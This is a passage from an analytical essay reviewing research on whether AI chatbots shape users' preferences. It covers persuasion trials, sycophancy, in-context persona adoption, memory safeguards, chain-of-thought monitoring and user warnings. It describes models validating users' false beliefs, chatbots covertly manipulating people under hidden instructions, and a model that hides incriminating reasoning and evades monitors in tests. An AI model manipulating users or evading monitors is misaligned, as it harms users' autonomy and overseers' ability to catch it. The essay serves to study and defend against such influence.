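| Plainly harmful acts | 0% | 4% |

A developer who trains a model for an honest sales job could therefore end up with one that argues for conspiracy theories. But when Chang and colleagues adjusted the model's hidden states, without changing its weights, to make it act evil, sycophantic or prone to fabrication, its attempts at persuasion did not rise consistently.

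The fine-tuned model may simply have learned to disagree. In all four published examples it contradicts the user, even one who says kidnapping is wrong. A model that contradicts everyone would score highly on this test, because every user started out doubting the claim. The researchers measured only attempts to persuade in the first reply, so the results don't show that the model had the goal of changing the user's mind.

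### Influence that nobody asked for

If training had left models with a drive to change people, some trace of it should appear in conversations where nobody asked for persuasion.

In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) simulated everyday conversations with five models and found at least one persuasive technique in 7,654 of 7,657 replies, compared with 63% of popular human replies to similar questions on Reddit. But their list of 40 techniques includes logical argument and encouragement, so a clear explanation of why the sky is blue could count, as could telling a depressed student that things will get better. The study didn't measure whether the replies changed anyone's views.

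*The AI's Poker Face* (2026) measured effects in spoken conversations with people. A model with no instructions to persuade moved opinions by 0.37 on the study's scale, compared with people who had no such conversation. Models instructed to persuade moved them by 0.96 when arguing for the same side and by 0.38 in the other direction when arguing against it. So a model can shift opinions without instructions about as much as another does with them. A consistent direction would also be consistent with a lean, since a model that keeps mentioning the same considerations will tend to move people the same way.

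*DeliberationBench* (2026) compared how people's views changed in 4,088 conversations with six models and in deliberative polls, where ordinary citizens discuss an issue at length before giving their opinion. In the conversations, individual views changed by an average of 0.94 or 1.30 points on a scale from 0 to 10, depending on the set of questions. The average changes on different issues were correlated with those in the polls. If the models had been moving people toward their own ends, there would be no particular reason to expect this correlation. It suggests that much of the influence came from people thinking about the issue with more information.

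The most direct evidence comes from real use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025, looking for ones that could lead a user to form false beliefs, make value judgments that weren't really her own, or act against her values. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, and Claude models classified the conversations.

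A severe risk of false beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations. The other two risks were rarer, though each occurred more than once in 10,000 conversations. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those on software.

Claude most often risked distorting users' beliefs by validating what they already thought. Users typically sought this validation and built on it, for example by taking each confirmation as further proof that someone was persecuting them. This is serious, but it looks much more like sycophancy than like an attempt to steer users toward preferences the model had chosen.

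The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened, such as a user saying that she regretted sending a message Claude had written. They found signs of false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and signs of actions against the user's values in 0.018%. They detected no cases of distorted value judgments, the category closest to preference shaping.

This is only mildly reassuring, because successful preference shaping would leave little to detect. Someone whose preferences have been shaped will probably endorse the new ones and express no regret. Sharma and colleagues could also see only one conversation at a time, so they could not have seen a change over several months.

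Their results on approval are more worrying. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk received a thumbs-up more often than average. A preference model (a system that scores replies during training) also sometimes scored the riskier reply higher, although its developers had trained it to value honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, the feedback contains an incentive for this sort of influence, but the results don't show that a deployed model pursues it.

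### An aim picked up in the conversation

A model could also pick up an aim from its context, without getting it from the operator or from training. It would have to represent a character or cause with goals of its own, keep writing in line with those goals, and apply them to the user. Sydney, the early Bing chatbot, did at least the first two of these.

In a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Berczi, Kim and colleagues showed that a small amount of text can make a model adopt a character. They put harmless questions and answers about Adolf Hitler's life, such as where he was born, in the context of Llama 3.3 70B. After about six of these, the model identified itself as Hitler half the time. Its alignment score on unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, fell from about 92 to 53 out of 100. On a wider set of 38 questions, the score fell less, from 91 to 74.

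They explain this by treating the model as weighing evidence about who it is supposed to be:

$$\log O(\text{persona} \mid \text{context}) = \text{prior} + \Delta_{\text{training}} + \Delta_{\text{context}}$$

Here $O$ is the odds that the model adopts the persona, and each $\Delta$ is the evidence added by fine-tuning or by the context. Suppose the odds start at 1 to 4,096 and each fact multiplies them by four. After six facts they are even, and after ten they are 256 to 1. The model could therefore show no sign of a persona for most of a conversation and then adopt it within a few messages.

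The effect has limits. Up to 90 facts about German cities, Israeli dishes or birds produced essentially no change, presumably because they don't point to any well-known character. Contrary evidence in the context could also partly undo a persona that GPT-4.1 had learned through fine-tuning. It recovered 68% of the lost alignment after two rounds of fine-tuning, but only 14% after five. An aim that came from training might be similarly hard to undo through context.

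Models' beliefs also change in context. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their position on a question, gave them a task, and asked again. After ten rounds of debate with another model about moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5's stated position had shifted in 54.7% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4's in 24.9%. The researchers had chosen safety questions on which the models already disagreed, which probably made their positions easier to change.

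A model's positions can also shift without anyone arguing with it. Grok 4's position shifted on 27.2% of political questions after it read long texts by political authors. When models looked up material themselves, the shifts were smaller, between 1.7% and 10.8%. Their actions shifted too, for example when they had to pick a tool that implied a political stance. In the persuasion experiments, stated beliefs mostly changed early, but actions kept changing as the conversation got longer.

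Neither study shows a model acquiring an aim to shape its user's preferences. Llama answered questions as Hitler without trying to convert anyone, and a model that has come to oppose gun control may have no aim to change the user's mind about it. In a private conversation, the user supplies most of the context, so the model's new opinions will often be ones the user already holds, and the model would reinforce them. It could push the user toward new views if its context also contained documents from someone else.

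I would first look at companion chatbots for an aim to shape users' preferences. Models learn from novels, which are full of jealous lovers, so a few weeks of romantic messages could lead a chatbot to play a character who wants the user to see less of her friends. Users sometimes give the chatbot a controlling role themselves. Sharma and colleagues found people who addressed Claude as "Master", asked its permission for everyday decisions and told it to control them, in some cases over more than 100 exchanges. Any aim to dominate these users would have come from their own messages.

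### Whether the aim survives the end of the conversation

A sceptic can accept all this and still doubt that a model would slowly shape a user's preferences. An ordinary chatbot helps with a cover letter on Monday and a recipe on Tuesday. Each task may give it a reason to influence the user for a few minutes, but the reason ends with the task. Without an aim that carries over from one conversation to the next, nothing connects Monday's influence to Tuesday's, however clever each strategy is.

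Bob's case shows how much this matters. An influenced Bob gives a score of −100 when the system does nothing, so an abandoned strategy is worse than none. Suppose each of his steps is a separate conversation, and each new conversation continues the strategy with probability $c$. Compared with leaving him alone, the first influence costs 110 points, each continuation gains 90, and the conversation in which the strategy lapses costs another 110. On average there are $c/(1-c)$ continuations before the lapse, so influence pays only if

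$$90 \times \frac{c}{1-c} > 220$$

which requires $c$ to be above 71%. An aim that turned up in half of Bob's conversations would lose points overall.

The strongest replies to the sceptic don't require the model to remember anything. A system prompt is there at the start of every conversation, so an operator's aim can have a $c$ close to 1. The weights are also the same each time, so a drive left by training would keep recurring. But the second reply depends on a drive that appears across very different tasks, and there is little evidence for one. The correlations Zaman and colleagues found are too noisy to rule out such a drive, but they don't support it.

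Persistent memory could carry an aim that began in one conversation into later ones. An agent that can save a note about Sentimental Archiving could in principle save one that reads "she relies on me more when I criticize her sister". The memory experiments found agents recording what users claimed or preferred, which is very different from recording a plan to influence the user.

At present, an operator is by far the most credible source of a lasting aim. A company that wants users to prefer its products has a motive, can repeat the instruction in every conversation, and can expect many models to follow it. Such an instruction easily satisfies the fourth premise, but the aim then comes from a person, whereas in the more alarming versions of the argument the model develops it on its own.

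The sceptic's argument also leaves out influence that builds up without a plan. For example, a chatbot might flatter a user every evening, and she might gradually come to want more flattery.

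## Whether the change reaches lasting preferences

An experimenter could test whether nightly flattery has made a user want more of it by asking her before and after a conversation. Most persuasion experiments do this, often with only minutes between the two questions. But a change in what she wants is only one of several possible reasons for her answer to change.

### Answers, beliefs, choices and preferences

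Take a woman who sings in a choir on Thursdays. She values a good practice at 10, a bad one at 0 and an evening at home at 5, and she thinks a practice has an 80% chance of being good. Suppose she picks the option with the highest expected value,

$$\text{value of an option} = \sum_o P(o)\,u(o)$$

where $P(o)$ is how probable she thinks an outcome is and $u(o)$ is how much she would value it. Choir is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, so she goes. A chatbot could affect this in four ways:

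| What changes | How it happens | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| Her answer | The chatbot criticizes the choir and asks what she thinks of it. She says "4" to avoid an argument. | Goes to choir |
| Her belief | The chatbot tells her that the new conductor is a bully. She now gives a good practice a 40% chance, so choir is worth 4. | Stays at home |
| Her choice | The chatbot offers to watch a film with her, which she values at 9. Choir is still worth 8. | Watches the film |
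| Her preference | After months of conversations, she enjoys singing with others less. A good practice is now worth 6 to her, so choir is worth 4.8. | Stays at home |

She misses choir in the last three cases, so we can't tell from her attendance alone what changed. In the second case, she would go back if she learned that the conductor was kind, and in the third, she would go back if the film were unavailable. Neither would bring her back in the fourth.

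The theory of preference shaping concerns the fourth case, a change in $u$. The other changes can still matter, because a system that maximizes her approval may raise it as much by giving her a false belief as by giving her a new preference. A changed choice can also change her preferences. For example, someone who misses choir for a year may lose her taste for it.

### Separating influence from drift

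Even a perfect measure of preferences would mislead an experimenter who only compared before with after. Suppose people rate how much they want to see friends in the evening, on a 100-point scale, in September and again in December:

| Group | September | December | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People given a companion chatbot | 70 | 60 | −10 |
| Similar people without one | 70 | 62 | −8 |

The chatbot reduced the wish to see friends by 2 points, since −10 − (−8) = −2. The other 8 points of the fall would have happened anyway, perhaps because of the dark evenings, but the simple difference attributes all 10 to the chatbot. The simple difference can also miss an effect. If the chatbot group had stayed at 70 while the others rose from 70 to 75, the simple difference would be zero and the real effect −5.

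This calculation, called difference-in-differences, works only if the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. Random assignment makes that likely. Measuring people several times also helps, because it can reveal existing trends and how much their answers vary from week to week. *Talk2AI* (2026) criticizes research on AI persuasion for often treating attitude change as a single end-point. In its dataset, each participant discussed one topic, such as climate change or maths anxiety, with the same model over four weeks.

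Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed comparing a recommender's users with how their preferences would have evolved under random recommendations. They measured the gap as

$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[x_t \cdot u_t^{\text{rec}} - x_t \cdot u_t^{\text{nat}}\right]$$

$x_t$ describes the item the user chooses at step $t$, $u_t^{\text{rec}}$ represents her preferences under the recommender, and $u_t^{\text{nat}}$ represents the preferences she would have had under random recommendations. If she now values a conspiracy video at 9 and would otherwise have valued it at 2, that video adds 7 to the total. A large $D$ is only a reason to investigate, because a welcome change can also produce one.

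A test of lasting preferences also has to continue after people stop using the chatbot. Someone whose chatbot tells her every evening that her friends don't understand her may want to see them less while this continues, but recover within two weeks of stopping. Finally, the test has to hold beliefs and options constant, for instance by giving everyone the same facts before asking them to choose.

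### Five days of personalized advice

The most detailed recent trial of how personalization affects people over several days is Google DeepMind's *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026). In it, 992 people, randomly split into three groups, discussed relationships with a chatbot for 15–20 minutes on each of five consecutive days. The control group's chatbot retained nothing between sessions. The memory group's chatbot received a cumulative summary of earlier conversations, and the survey group's chatbot received a profile based on a long questionnaire the person had filled in beforehand.

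Most of what changed over the five days changed in every group, as the main results show:

| Outcome | Over the five days | Difference made by personalization |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling close to the chatbot | Rose | None found |
| Finding it competent and useful | Rose | None found |
| Reported depth and intimacy of conversations | Rose | None found |
| Personal disclosures counted in the messages | Rose | Rose faster with memory |
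| Readiness to take its advice | Rose | Started lower in both personalized groups; the survey group then rose faster than the control group |
| Comfort asking people for advice | Fell in the control and memory groups | No similar fall in the survey group |
| Finding it acceptable to seek advice from chatbots | Rose | Lower at the end in both personalized groups |
| Finding it acceptable to seek care from chatbots | Rose | Lower at the end with memory |
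| Finding it acceptable to seek friendship from chatbots or tell them intimate things | Rose | None found |

People's ratings of closeness rose each day by about a fifth of their ordinary day-to-day variation. Personalization had no detectable effect on regret, people's confidence in their own abilities, their comfort asking a chatbot for advice, or how creepy or likeable they found the chatbot. In a final task, the personalized groups did not accept more of the impossible suggestions than the control group, but the memory group accepted more of the plausible ones.

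Some of the differences may be due to chance. The results on plausible suggestions, counted disclosures, readiness to take advice and what people found acceptable came from exploratory analyses that did not correct for the number of tests. The memory group was also less ready to take advice after the first session, when its chatbot had nothing to remember. The researchers suggest that differences in the chatbots' instructions may explain this.

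The fall in comfort with human advisers is the result closest to preference shaping. After the trial, people were more comfortable asking the chatbot for advice than asking acquaintances, friends or experts. The survey group ended up significantly more comfortable with experts than the control group did, and a similar difference for friends narrowly missed significance. Because everyone in the trial used a chatbot, the design can isolate the effect of personalization, but it can't separate the effect of talking to a chatbot from that of spending a week thinking about one's relationships. Measurements stopped on the fifth day, so it is unclear whether any of these changes lasted.

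Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge another gap in the trial. They told the models to use what people had stated and not to speculate about anything else, so the results don't show what happens when a model infers a user's traits for itself and adjusts to them. The argument about inference-time influence relies on that ability.

### A month with ChatGPT

A longer trial measured something closer to a preference. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) worked with OpenAI to study 981 people who talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned participants to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their choice. Before and after the 28 days, participants said whether they would choose to talk about personal issues with AI and, separately, with a human.

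| Topics | Would choose AI | Would choose a human |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Free choice | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

Nothing in the design required ChatGPT to promote itself. Yet compared with the non-personal group, the personal group moved 12.8 percentage points toward choosing AI and 8.8 points away from choosing a human. In the free-choice group, the move away from choosing a human was not statistically significant.

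The two groups differed by 11 points on choosing AI at the start, so comparing only their final answers would nearly double the apparent effect. Uneven dropout may partly explain this initial gap, since the study enrolled 2,539 people and analysed fewer than half of them. Shi and colleagues adjusted for people's initial answers and still found a clear effect.

The table could reflect changed beliefs as much as changed preferences. In two shorter experiments, the researchers had people describe an emotional experience for five minutes to either a chatbot or a human stranger. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who talked to the chatbot would choose AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who talked to a person. People who had wanted a human but got the chatbot also came to think much better of its emotional support. They may still have wanted the same kind of support but learned that a chatbot could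 provide it.

The decline in choosing a human is harder to explain this way, because people could say yes to both. But the 28-day trial relied on what people said they would choose, without tracking whom they confided in, and it had no follow-up.

### After the conversations stop

Several experiments do have a follow-up, but they mostly measure beliefs rather than preferences. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), GPT-4 Turbo argued with people who believed a conspiracy theory, using evidence chosen to address each person's reasons for believing it. A control group talked to the AI about something unrelated. The conversations reduced belief in the theory by about 20%. In the first of two experiments, the researchers asked people again after 10 days and two months, and the effect was still there.

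*Science* issued an expression of concern about the study after the researchers found inconsistencies in their dataset, Retraction Watch reports in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. The researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently, and a code-merging error had added extra rows to the public data, according to a notice summarized by Meagan Phelan. The corrected data from Costello and colleagues, released in September 2026, cover 748 people in the first experiment and 1,346 in the second. The researchers say the findings stand, and the corrected record still shows a reduction of about 20% that lasted two months.

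This is good evidence that one conversation can change a belief for months. But someone who stops believing that the moon landing was faked may still want what she wanted before, including honesty from her government. The conversations also weakened belief in unrelated conspiracy theories. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* describes later experiments with 1,514 Americans that suggest some resistance to conspiracy theories about future events. People may have become more sceptical of such claims, but that would still be a change in how they judge evidence.

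*General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports a change in a general attitude, people's readiness to accept that they might be wrong. Among 400 participants, those who had a reflective conversation with an AI gained 0.187 points relative to a control group, and the gain was almost the same 14 days later. The control group and follow-up make the study a useful model for research on preferences.

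*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest claim. In the study, 53 people rated how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale and then discussed some of them with a chatbot. The chatbot argued for leniency if the rating was above five and for strictness if it was below. Average ratings of the harshly judged acts fell from 7.48 to 6.98 right after the conversation and 6.81 about two weeks later. Only 26 people had acts they judged leniently, and their average ratings of those acts rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then 4.67.

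Extreme ratings tend to move toward the average when people repeat them, even without any persuasion. If two ratings of the same act have a correlation of $\rho$ and equal spread, the expected second rating is

$$\text{average} + \rho \times (\text{first rating} - \text{average})$$

If ratings averaged 6 and the correlation between first and second ratings were 0.7, an act first rated 7.48 would fall to 7.04, and one first rated 3.19 would rise to 4.03. That would account for most of the immediate shift in both directions. Ratings in the control conversations hardly changed, but the main comparison pooled high and low control ratings, so falls in the high ratings and rises in the low ones could have cancelled out. Teng and colleagues report that further checks ruled out this movement toward the average as the explanation. The correlation in their data may also be higher than 0.7, which would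 make the movement smaller.

Even if the shifts are real, "moral values" may be too strong a term. People rated particular acts differently, but their views on punishment changed much less consistently.

The evidence on political opinions covers the longest period. David Rand, one of the researchers, told AFP that about half of the persuasive effect remained after a month in Britain and a third in the United States (Vanguard, *AI chatbots can influence voters*, 2025). In the contests with expert persuaders, 14% of the AI's effect remained after five to ten months. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that effects lasting this long are unlikely to come only from inattention or from people saying what researchers wanted to hear. So some opinions do change, though most of the change fades.

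### What interrupts a strategy, and what lets it continue

A strategy that a model devises while in use has to last long enough to work. If the model has no memory between conversations, the strategy is lost when the conversation ends. The model might devise it again the next day, but it would have no record of its progress and might repeat the same criticism of the user's friend as if it were new.

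Memory can preserve a strategy, but often imperfectly. Suppose the software rewrites its summary of a user every night, and each detail has a 95% chance of surviving each rewrite. A given detail then has a 21% chance of lasting 30 nights and about a 1% chance of lasting 90. The summary may also omit the strategy from the start, because it describes the user, while the strategy would be in the chatbot's own replies or reasoning.

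Replacing the model can also interrupt an attempt to shape a user's preferences. If the old model's aim came from its weights, the new model may not share it. The new model may also respond differently to the same notes, and a user who liked the old model's manner may dislike the new one's. But an operator's instruction can stay the same after the replacement.

Persistent memory relaxes these limits, especially if it keeps old text word for word. A new model could then read its predecessor's plan and continue it. Even a memory that lost the plan one time in ten would be good enough in Bob's case, where influence was worthwhile if each conversation had a more than 71% chance of continuing the strategy.

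An agent that runs for days could go further, because it can keep a task open between the user's messages. If it also managed her calendar, it could see whether she had gone to choir instead of guessing from her tone, and could schedule other things on Thursdays. It would get clearer feedback than a chatbot and have more ways to influence her. Long runs still produce more text than a model can keep in its context, so agents depend on summaries too. None of the trials described here tested such an agent's effect on people's preferences.

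### Influence that adds up without a plan

Preferences could also change a great deal with no strategy at all. Suppose each day's conversation moves a user by $\varepsilon$ points in the same direction, and a fraction $r$ of the accumulated change survives to the next day. The total change $x$ then follows

$$x_{t+1} = r\,x_t + \varepsilon$$

and levels off at $\varepsilon/(1-r)$. With $r = 0.97$, about 40% of a single day's effect remains after a month, which is close to what Hackenburg and colleagues found for political opinions in 2025. If each conversation moves her by a tenth of a point, the total never exceeds 3.3 points.

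If nothing faded, the total would reach 36.5 points in a year. An intermediate case may be more realistic, because a steady loss of 3% a day would leave almost nothing after ten months, whereas the later experiments found that 14% remained. If 14% of each day's effect were permanent, that part alone would add up to about 5 points in a year. These estimates assume that the hundredth conversation has as much effect as the first, which nobody has established. They also assume that every conversation moves her in the same direction. If each were equally likely to move her either way, and nothing faded, the total after a year would typically be only about 2 points.

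Unplanned influence can also reinforce itself, for example if talking to a chatbot about personal matters makes someone more likely to choose a chatbot next time. Recommenders can have a similar effect. In simulations by Carroll and colleagues, a recommender that optimized only for immediate engagement still pushed users' preferences toward the same place. A recommender trained on long-term engagement did so more strongly and scored 35% worse on their measure of unwanted shifts.

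Removing a model's memory can help distinguish planning from accumulation. A model needs some record to carry out a plan over several days, but it can repeat a habit such as flattery without one. In the trial by Akbulut and colleagues, people grew closer to a chatbot without memory about as fast as they did to one with notes. Repeated contact was evidently enough, and the result gives no reason to suspect a plan. But these models had no known aim that a plan would serve, so the trial doesn't show what a model with such an aim would do.

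Even if removing memory weakened the influence, that wouldn't prove planning, because notes also help a model please the user in the moment. In a second test, researchers could give the model an explicit goal, such as getting the user to choose a premium plan, and observe what it does after she chooses it. A planner should stop pushing or move on to something else, while a model with a habit of praising the premium plan would probably keep praising it. A planner might also accept a few weeks of lower ratings for a later benefit, which would be hard to explain as a habit of pleasing people.

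## Which safeguards reach influence devised at inference time

A safeguard can stop influence only by taking away something the influence depends on. The argument about inference-time influence has five premises, and most safeguards act on just one or two of them:

| What the influence needs | Safeguards that act on it | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of how people are influenced | Removing manipulative text from the training data | Lessons from ordinary novels and psychology books |
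| Information about the user | Limits on what memory stores and retrieves | Whatever the user says in the current conversation |
| A way to find a strategy | Reading the chain of thought, withholding satisfaction scores | Habits and imitation, which need no plan |
| An aim | Training that does not reward influence, rules for operators | An aim that comes from the prompt or the conversation |
| Time, and a user who responds | Warnings to users, memory that expires | Pleasant influence that the user welcomes |

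Removing a model's knowledge of persuasion looks the least practical of these safeguards. Manipulative text is hard to filter out of training data, and a model without any information about why people change their minds would be a poor tutor or counsellor.

### Training that does not reward influence

Developers can shorten the optimization horizon, so that training rewards each reply only for the user's immediate reaction. They can filter manipulative conversations out of the training data. They can also use context swapping, so that the later benefits of each act of influence go to a different learner.

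These measures affect the tendencies a model acquires in training, but they don't limit what it can later work out from its context, including plans much longer than its training episodes. In the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro got its covert goals from the prompt, so a cleaner reward signal in training would not have removed them.

The training signal still matters because it determines whether a strategy becomes more common. Suppose a model writes a plan to influence the user in 1 conversation in 1,000. If training rewards the plan and each round doubles the odds that the model writes it, the plan will appear in about half of conversations after ten rounds. If training never rewards the plan, the rate may stay at 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a service with a million conversations a day would still produce 1,000 plans a day, compared with about 500,000 after ten rounds of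 reward.

A short training horizon protects against strategies that start badly, as Bob's did, but even one-step training will reinforce a string of compliments. Filters remove only the manipulation they recognize, as Williams and colleagues found with their booking assistant.

### Limiting what a chatbot knows about the user

Developers can intervene when memory software saves a note, when it retrieves one, or when it arranges the notes for the model to read. Bensal and colleagues blame the saving stage for most of the sycophancy they found with their MIST benchmark. The three small changes they propose to a memory system substantially reduced sycophancy, and the system recalled facts at least as well as existing systems. Hu and colleagues proposed Self-ReCheck, which filters out memories the model does not need at the retrieval stage.

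Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, tested the arrangement stage. Chatbots often receive their memories as one long list, so a note about a user's divorce may sit next to one about her taste in music and affect an answer about music. The researchers kept the memories and the models the same but sorted the notes under headings such as health, finance and romantic relationships. One version used eleven fixed headings, and another let the language model doing the sorting add its own.

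The evaluation ran seven models on PersistBench and counted two kinds of failure: letting a memory intrude on an unrelated question, and failing to use a memory that would have helped. In the table below, "about" marks the two averages calculated from the published reductions.

| How the model received its memories | Memory intruded | Helpful memory went unused |
|---|---|---|
| Plain list | 56.2% | 23.3% |
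| Fixed headings | about 50.5% | 24.4% |
| Fixed and added headings | about 47.4% | 20.7% |
| Plain list, with an instruction to ignore memories unless clearly necessary | 28.1% | 31.6% |
| Fixed and added headings, with the same instruction | 25.4% | 30.7% |
| Only memories similar enough to the question | 24.4% | 71.3% |

Adding headings where needed cut intrusions by a modest 8.8 percentage points without reducing usefulness. The instruction to ignore unnecessary memories halved intrusions on its own, but the model then missed helpful memories somewhat more often. Retrieving only similar memories prevented slightly more intrusions but made memory nearly useless.

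Sorting barely reduced sycophancy, which fell from 96.5% to about 95%. The rate is so high partly because PersistBench consists of cases chosen to make models fail. But headings also wouldn't help much because, when a user asks about diet, her mistaken belief about diet is under the right heading, and the model will find it there.

*Memadapter* (2026) argues that developers cannot always recognize a risky memory from its content. A note that a user admires her brother is harmless when she wants help with a birthday card, but it could slant advice about lending him money. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) therefore tests whether an agent can ignore, limit, update or use a memory as the situation requires. Mao and colleagues also call for tests of filters on what agents save, including how much useful personalization remains after filtering.

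All this work aims to stop memories from distorting answers by accident. Headings alone offer little protection against a deliberate strategy, because the model can still read everything under them. A stricter system would show the model only the category that a question requires. Signs that a user is easily led, such as a timeshare purchase or a habit of accepting the first restaurant suggested, would then stay separate, and each is weak evidence on its own.

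A companion chatbot trying to weaken a user's friendships could get around even a rule that it retrieve memories only for a legitimate reason, since a conversation about her friends would provide one. Limits on memory also can't remove persuasive power that doesn't come from memory, and personalization added very little in Hackenburg and colleagues' large British study. A filter that rejected notes about how to influence the user, but not notes about the user, would be more directly useful against a plan that runs over many sessions, but none of these experiments tested one.

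Operators can also withhold ratings, session lengths, return visits and other signs of the user's satisfaction from the chatbot. This would slow in-context trial and error. If the chatbot has to guess her satisfaction from her tone, and this raises the standard deviation of its measurements from 10 points to 25, it needs about 390 trials of each approach, instead of 63, to detect a 5-point difference.

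It is unclear how much this would change in practice, because true scores made little difference in Kwon and colleagues' experiments but a large one in Monea and colleagues'. Operators also can't withhold a message like "please stop asking about my sister" without making the chatbot worse at its job. They can still keep retention figures out of the prompt. Some of the models Zaman and colleagues tested changed their behaviour when the prompt mentioned a performance metric, so including these figures may give a model a goal as well as feedback.

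### Reading the reasoning

When a model plans in its chain of thought, a monitor (usually another language model) can read the plan and flag the conversation or block the reply. For example, the model might write that the user will rely on it more once she has quarrelled with her sister. Monitoring the chain of thought is the most direct safeguard against explicit planning, since it can catch a new strategy the first time it appears there.

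A monitor that looks for plans to change users against their wishes has to find rare cases without raising too many false alarms. Suppose 100 out of a million conversations contain such a plan. A monitor that catches 90% of these plans and wrongly flags 1% of other conversations would find 90 plans and raise about 10,000 false alarms. It would also have trouble telling some good plans from bad ones. An AI coach that writes "help her come to enjoy running" is planning to change a preference, but the client may have asked it to.

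A chain of thought can also leave out the real cause of an answer. The therapy chatbots that Williams and colleagues studied nearly always described harmful advice as good for the user, and the frontier models that Transluce studied rarely mentioned adapting to the user. If a model wrote down only half its plans, the monitor in the example would find 45 of them.

Recent evidence casts doubt on whether monitors can rely on a model's chain of thought. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that Astra is harder to monitor this way than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. These findings come mostly from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. In other tests, Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety restrictions. Even so, OpenAI concludes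 that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their chains of thought.

The overview also says OpenAI now monitors all of Astra's tool-using work for outside customers. That monitoring would cover an agent that manages a user's calendar, but not necessarily a chat about her friends.

Monitoring could become harder still if models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were alarmed by OpenAI's use of looped Transformers in Astra, a design that runs text through the same network layers repeatedly. They were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs a forecasting organization, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for readable reasoning.

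If a model influenced a user without planning to, even a completely accurate chain of thought would contain no plan. A chatbot that flatters a user every evening out of habit might write in its chain of thought only that she seems sad and could use some encouragement. A monitor could look for flattery in the replies instead, but each reply might look harmless, and the change in the user would appear only over months.

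### Warning the user

Warnings to users can work against both planned and unplanned influence because they affect how the user responds. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on such warnings in which 488 Americans asked a chatbot for advice on a topic such as managing money. The chatbot, which ran on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, had instructions to steer them toward a harmful belief without revealing that it had an agenda.

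About half of the participants used an interface called DISARM. After the chatbot's third reply, they saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, tags marked replies that applied emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Participants could click on a reply to see the manipulative phrase highlighted, along with how it might work and the hidden incentive behind it. They could also view a summary of the whole conversation.

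Participants without DISARM moved an average of 15.3 points toward the chatbot's goal on a 100-point scale, compared with 3.3 points for those with it. After adjustment for topic, the difference was 12.1 points (95% confidence interval 7.9 to 16.3). DISARM users also trusted the chatbot's intentions much less, but only 4.6% of their messages challenged its motives, and 40.5% offered no resistance.

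Smith and colleagues describe the result as a 78% reduction. That percentage is less certain than the 12-point gap, because the software offered people topics they had rated low, and low ratings tend to rise when people rate the same topics again. If this effect accounted for 3 points of the movement in each group, DISARM would have prevented nearly all the persuasion.

The more serious limit is that DISARM identified tactics by reading the written plan in which the chatbot chose its tactic before each reply. When the researchers tried to detect tactics from the conversation alone, a language model's labels agreed with those of two human annotators hardly better than chance, and the humans agreed only moderately with each other. The experiment therefore shows what disclosure could do with almost perfect detection, which a deployed product would not have. If a model planned privately or did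 not plan, such an interface would have nothing reliable to display.

The chatbot was also unusually easy to blame, since it had explicit instructions to manipulate people toward something harmful. Every participant talked to this chatbot, so the experiment doesn't show whether the same warnings would make people reject good advice from an honest one. The experiment also tested all the parts of DISARM together in a single session and measured beliefs rather than lasting preferences. Smith and colleagues note that warnings may lose their effect as people get used to them, which would matter a great deal for influence that takes months.

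Much simpler warnings can also help. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Before a political conversation with a language model, some participants read a short notice warning that people can prompt such models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may present information selectively. The notice reduced the change in participants' views by about half and did not significantly lower their general trust in AI. Also telling participants which side the model would argue for had no detectable further effect. The study has not yet been peer reviewed. Any chatbot could display the notice, since it doesn't require a detector.

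Live detection from text alone has had some success where the manipulation was obvious. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) tested a cartoon dog that watched people's conversations with a chatbot. The study divided 150 participants among four versions of the dog and a control group without it. In the most successful version, the dog barked and displayed a dismissible prompt when a separate model detected a manipulative reply. People in this group followed 53.7% of manipulative recommendations, compared with 71.7% in the control group. Neither making people write a response to each warning nor briefing them beforehand helped significantly.

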